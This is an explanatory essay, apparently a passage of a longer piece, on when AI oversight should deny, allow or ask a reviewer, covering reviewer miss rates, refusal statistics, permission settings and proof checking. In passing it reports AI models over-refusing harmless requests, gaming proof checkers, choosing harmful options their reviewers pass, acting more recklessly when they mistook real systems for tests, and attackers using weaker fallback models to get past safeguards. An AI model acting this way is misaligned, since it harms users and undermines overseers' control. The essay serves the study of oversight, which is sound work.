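A better reviewer makes asking worthwhile for both smaller and larger harms. With a poor one, asking is best only in a narrow band.

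The model assumes that reviewers never stop a harmless action. If they stop a share f of harmless actions, asking loses a further f(1 − p)B. In the outside test of auto mode on requests with unclear limits, the classifier missed 70% of unauthorized changes and blocked 32% of authorized ones. If "unauthorized" counts as "harmful", those rates turn the gain of 0.729 into a loss of 0.77, and denying is again the best option. Whether asking is worthwhile with the same classifier therefore depends on how clearly the user stated the task.

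LookOut, a Microsoft calendar assistant from the late 1990s, used much the same reasoning. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how it read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Below one threshold it did nothing, above a higher one it opened the calendar and filled in the details, and between the two it asked the user. The thresholds could change with the situation. For example, an unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability before acting. But its worst mistake was an unwanted window or a wrong calendar entry, and the user it asked knew whether they wanted to schedule a meeting.

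### When a question is worth asking

Not every reviewer knows more than the agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking, not simply wherever it is most uncertain. If the office manager knows nothing about the old meeting either, asking the manager takes time and gains nothing, so the agent should ask the payroll team instead.

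The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share a busy person's attention. While an agent waits for a reply, one more search is worthwhile if

cost of a search < q × (η + w/a)

where q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's answer, w is the cost of waiting for one period, and a is the chance that the person is free in any period. Suppose a search costs 0.01, an answer 0.05 and each period of waiting 0.02, and the manager is free one period in ten. A successful search then saves 0.25, so the agent should keep looking as long as its chance of success is above 4%. It could check whether anyone has accepted an invitation to the old meeting since the spring.

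These rules have no effect if the agent doesn't follow them. *DelegationBench* (2026) used 156 scenarios to test whether models ask when they should. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. A developer who tests an agent with a questionnaire will therefore overestimate how often it asks during real tasks.

### An unknown p and a biased sample

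For a single decision, overseers need only the average of p. A 10% chance that p is 0.01 and a 90% chance that it is zero have the same expected consequences as a p of exactly 0.001. But that average is hard to estimate. In the example, allowing beats denying only if fewer than one action in 2,001 is harmful. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, overseers would need to see about 6,000 such actions, none of them harmful.

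The agent may know more about a particular proposal than its overseer does. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies this situation. In its model, the person knows what they want, the AI knows how good its proposals are, and neither can see what the other knows. An office agent knows whether it checked the attendance records before it proposed the deletion. If the agent leaves this out of its request, the manager has to apply the same average p to careful and careless proposals.

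Experience with typical actions can also mislead, because an agent that searches for the best option doesn't choose a typical one. Suppose each option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, and harmful options score higher because they ignore a cost that the others respect. If the agent compares n independent options and takes the highest-scoring one, the chance that it picks a harmful option is

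1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is about 1% for ten options, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. In the running example, denying is better than asking the good reviewer once the agent compares just five options. This is an extreme case, since harmful options don't always score higher and a wider search may also find more valuable harmless ones. But it explains why a weak agent's safety record may not carry over to a strong one. If the agent responds to each block by moving on to a similar option, blocking bad options as they appear doesn't restore the old p.

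The search can also lower d, because an agent trained to win approval may find the harmful proposals that its reviewer is most likely to pass.

### Irreversible harm and shared mistakes

When outcomes are averaged, 2,000 gains of 1 offset one loss of 2,000. This is reasonable for a company that can repair the damage and carry on, but wrong if the loss ends the company, because the later gains never arrive.

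The good reviewer misses about one harmful action in every 9,000 actions. The chance of at least one such miss is about 10% over 1,000 actions and 67% over 10,000. Asking has the best average result for each action, but a company that would not survive the harm probably won't survive 10,000 actions. If the agent can easily undo a mistake, H might be only 10. Allowing then gains 0.989 per action and asking gains 0.948, so the company should let the agent go ahead.

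Shared mistakes also make averages misleading. Suppose 10,000 companies run copies of the same agent, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping its company's records this year. The expected number of losses is ten, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, about ten companies lose their records and the others can help them recover. If all the copies share one flaw, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens and a 0.1% chance that every company loses its records at once, with no unaffected company left to help.

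Adding reviewers is less useful when they make the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each miss 11% of harmful actions would both miss 1.2%, but two copies of one reviewer may still miss 11%. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, even people and software shared some mistakes. Testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with the roughly 16 they would have caught at their overall rate. Anthropic also found that the strengthened classifier missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught, so updating every copy of a reviewer at once can introduce the same new mistake in all of them.

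Mistakes can build on one another within a single system too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model in which each unreviewed action becomes more dangerous as the share of unreviewed actions rises. If h is the harm to expect from an unreviewed action when there are few of them, and β measures how fast errors spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is

(c − h)/(2βh)

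provided this lies between 0 and 1. If h is a third of the cost of a review and β is about 1.3, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed and check the rest. Without the spread of errors, it would check none of them. The model is conceptual and its numbers are not measurements, but it gives a reason to review some low-risk actions even when each review costs more than the harm it would prevent on its own.

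### What refusals cost

Assuming that denying is worth zero favors default-deny, because it ignores what people lose when an AI refuses a harmless request. Developers measure such refusals with prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several public collections of these prompts through six models in August 2026. For Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier also stopped some prompts, and the table shows these after the plus sign.

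| Collection | Harmless prompts | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% + 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% + 17.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7% + 13.0% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

Models now make few mistakes on the older XSTest but still refuse many prompts in the newer collections. Those prompts are unusually hard to tell from harmful ones, so the 26% figure is not an estimate of how often a model refuses ordinary requests. Jordan also found that rewording a request can reduce the loss of usefulness. When 265 refused requests for usable material, such as code or instructions, were reworded to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them.

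Refusals of harmless requests are much more common in some fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts at harmless prompts under the baseline framing, though the sample was only twelve prompts, each tried five times. Under the same framing, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 each refused fewer than 1% of all the test's prompts, including the more sensitive ones. Under another framing, both refused about a third, and Amazon Nova Pro's rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%. A researcher's access to help therefore depended on the framing as well as the model.

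Frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found that their refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% and had almost no correlation with how often they complied with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Airavata, the model that refused most, still complied with 11.7% of harmful requests. Many false blocks therefore come from poor judgment and prevent no harm. Loosening a given model may still let more harm through, however, since auto mode's slower check reduced false blocks but increased misses.

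Restrictions aimed at one subject can also interfere with others. In September 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as both Claude Fable 5.1, which has strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones and is open only to vetted users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, compares their published scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier version of its security safeguards, which intervened even though none of the tasks concerned computer security. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the exact loss in performance is uncertain.

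When Fable's safeguards stop a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers planted malicious instructions for the agent to read. All the successful attacks came through responses from such fallback models, and none succeeded in the 2,826 responses from Fable itself. Passing a suspicious request to a weaker model can therefore increase the risk that the block was meant to reduce.

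Failing to act can also do direct harm. In the burst-pipe example, leaving the meetings in the flooded room was worse than almost any way of moving them. If denying an action causes harm L, the value of denying it in the model is −L instead of zero. With the numbers used above, allowing is better than denying when L is more than 1.001. paddo recalls a similar problem in security, where responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found in July 2026 that safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Whenever a safeguard refuses to help the defender, the attacker gains time.

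### Rules that users switch off

A strict rule also does not protect users who have turned it off. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start without permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. In June 2026, 43% of users had a rule that let the agent run almost anything through a language such as Python, and the share of users with manual rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

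Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had a similar problem. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that the agent asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions and that users approved 97.1% of these requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched approvals off from the start.

In the running example, suppose a quarter of users switch off whatever rule the developer chooses, and their agents take every action unchecked. Default-deny is then worth −0.25 per action instead of zero, and the value of asking the good reviewer falls from 0.73 to 0.30. If more users switch off a strict rule than a mild one, the comparison shifts further toward asking or allowing.

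Developers can respond by making review less of a nuisance. Kiro now applies the user's own rules first and sends whatever they don't cover to a language model, which approves the action, blocks it or refers it to the user. During a week of internal use, the rules covered about 70% of actions. Of the remaining 30%, the model referred about 2% to the user and blocked fewer than 1% outright. The median review took less than a second, so c is very low, but Giri and Raina don't report how many harmful actions the model missed.

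### Proofs found by unapproved methods

Perhaps the best argument for default-allow is that overseers can't approve a good idea before someone has had it. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics by routes that no overseer had approved in advance. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company fully formulated its results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

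In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code and that versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. No committee could have reviewed a proof of that length step by step. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

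In the deny, allow or ask model, this works because a wrong proof does little damage if the checker rejects it, so H is small. The checker catches nearly every error, so d is close to 1. Running it also takes little work compared with finding the proof. Mathematicians can therefore let an AI try any line of argument.

Torres lists four things to establish about a Lean proof: that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's core. Software can do most of this work, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. An AI that wrote both the statement and the proof could prove something easier by accident, or add an assumption that makes the result worthless. Members of the Lean community (2025) had discussed how people might cheat such checks,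 and one of them urged the others to consider how to specify target theorems so that a checker can confirm their proof. In effect, default-allow applies to how the AI finds a proof, but default-deny applies to the result, because only a proof of the approved statement is accepted.

The same arrangement can work outside mathematics when a complete check is possible before anything happens. A complete check is hard to write even for a simple program. If a specification requires only that a sorting function return its items in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the function to return all the original items.

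For the office agent, a program could check, before applying a proposed calendar, that forty people have a room and that no existing meeting has lost one. This would allow the plan to book two small rooms with a folding wall between them, if the building records mention the wall. But the program couldn't tell whether the payroll team still attends the old meeting, because that information isn't in the calendar. It would have to protect the meeting or ask.

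Checking the result also doesn't show how the AI reached it. A proof is just as valid if the AI broke into someone's computer to find it. During the security tests in which Claude models entered real companies' systems, the models were searching for a hidden piece of text, and a program that checked only the text would not have detected the intrusions. Mathematicians can safely leave the choice of method to the AI only if it works in an environment where its methods can't hurt anyone.

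Most real-world actions meet these conditions only in part. An engineer can test a database change on a copy and compare every record before touching the original, but a company can't check a negotiation, a medical treatment or an email to 40,000 customers this way, because much of the result depends on how people react.

### How an allowlist grows

Under default-deny, if an agent never tries anything outside the allowlist, overseers never get the evidence they would need to extend it. They can learn about some of the missing behaviors from complaints about false blocks, but not about strategies that nobody has thought of.

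Suppose a new kind of action is either safe or causes harm once in 500 uses, and overseers consider these equally likely. The average p is 0.001, so with H at 2,000 and no good reviewer, they are right to deny the action today. But if it is safe and they expect to use it 10,000 times, denying it forever loses 10,000 in usefulness. Now suppose they can test it 1,500 times in a setting where harm would show up but do no damage, and each test takes resources worth 0.05, or 75 in total. If the action were dangerous, there would be only a 5% chance that no test showed harm, so a clean record would make allowing the action worthwhile.

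LookOut had an easy way to gather such evidence. In its manual mode, it took no action on its own, but users could have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted. They could then point at the icon to read what it would have done. The office agent could similarly list the actions it would have taken, and the manager could review them on Fridays. The list would show which actions the agent would choose, but not what their results would have been.

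A sandbox reveals more of the consequences. On a copy of the calendar, the agent can delete the old series and confirm that the large room becomes free. But the copy has no payroll team, so the trial won't show people arriving to find the room occupied. The agent may also behave differently if it believes it is in a test, as Mythos 5 did when it mistook real systems for simulated ones and acted more recklessly. Sandboxed trials are therefore better at finding technical side effects than harm to people.

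Developers can then let a few people use the new ability in practice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one such scheme. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with deliberately overstrict safeguards, which intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It gave a small group of security professionals the same model as Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. In September, according to the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Anthropic let everyone use Fable to look for weaknesses in source code. It kept a wide margin around more dangerous work and accepted that this would block some harmless requests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that by November, organizations in security and biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version through expanded verification programs.

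Such a trial provides good evidence about usefulness and accidents but much less about deliberate misuse, because the developer chose the participants for their trustworthiness. A year without incidents among vetted defenders doesn't show that the public would use the same ability as responsibly.

Overseers also need to know what a restricted model could do if its restrictions failed. They can find out by removing the restrictions under controlled conditions. Anthropic assessed the risks of its September model on Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, rather than on Fable. When developers have tried to remove an ability through training, evaluators can briefly retrain a copy and see how fast the ability returns. Lee and colleagues used this method to tell whether a model's Korean was suppressed or absent. Evaluators can also attack the safeguards directly. According to paddo, Trajectory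 Labs sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours. The model never produced a working exploit on its own, but the testers obtained four by bringing in a second, weaker model. These tests can find only the abilities that someone thinks to look for, but they let overseers examine a dangerous ability without first permitting its use.

Once overseers have some evidence, they can add an action to the allowlist with limits, such as a daily cap or a requirement that the agent be able to undo it. The company might let its agent delete abandoned meetings only if the organizer has left, nobody has accepted an invitation for three months, and the agent has given all the invitees two weeks' notice. If someone objects, the company learns that its conditions missed something before anyone has lost a room.

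The number of harmless trials needed to justify adding an action to the allowed list depends on the stakes. If a harmful outcome is 100 times as bad as a harmless one is good, about 300 harmless trials are enough to be 95% confident that allowing the action is better than denying it. If the ratio is a million, about three million are needed. The trials must also be representative of future use. Overseers will rarely be able to collect that many for actions that could cause a catastrophe, and a single failure during the trials could cause one.
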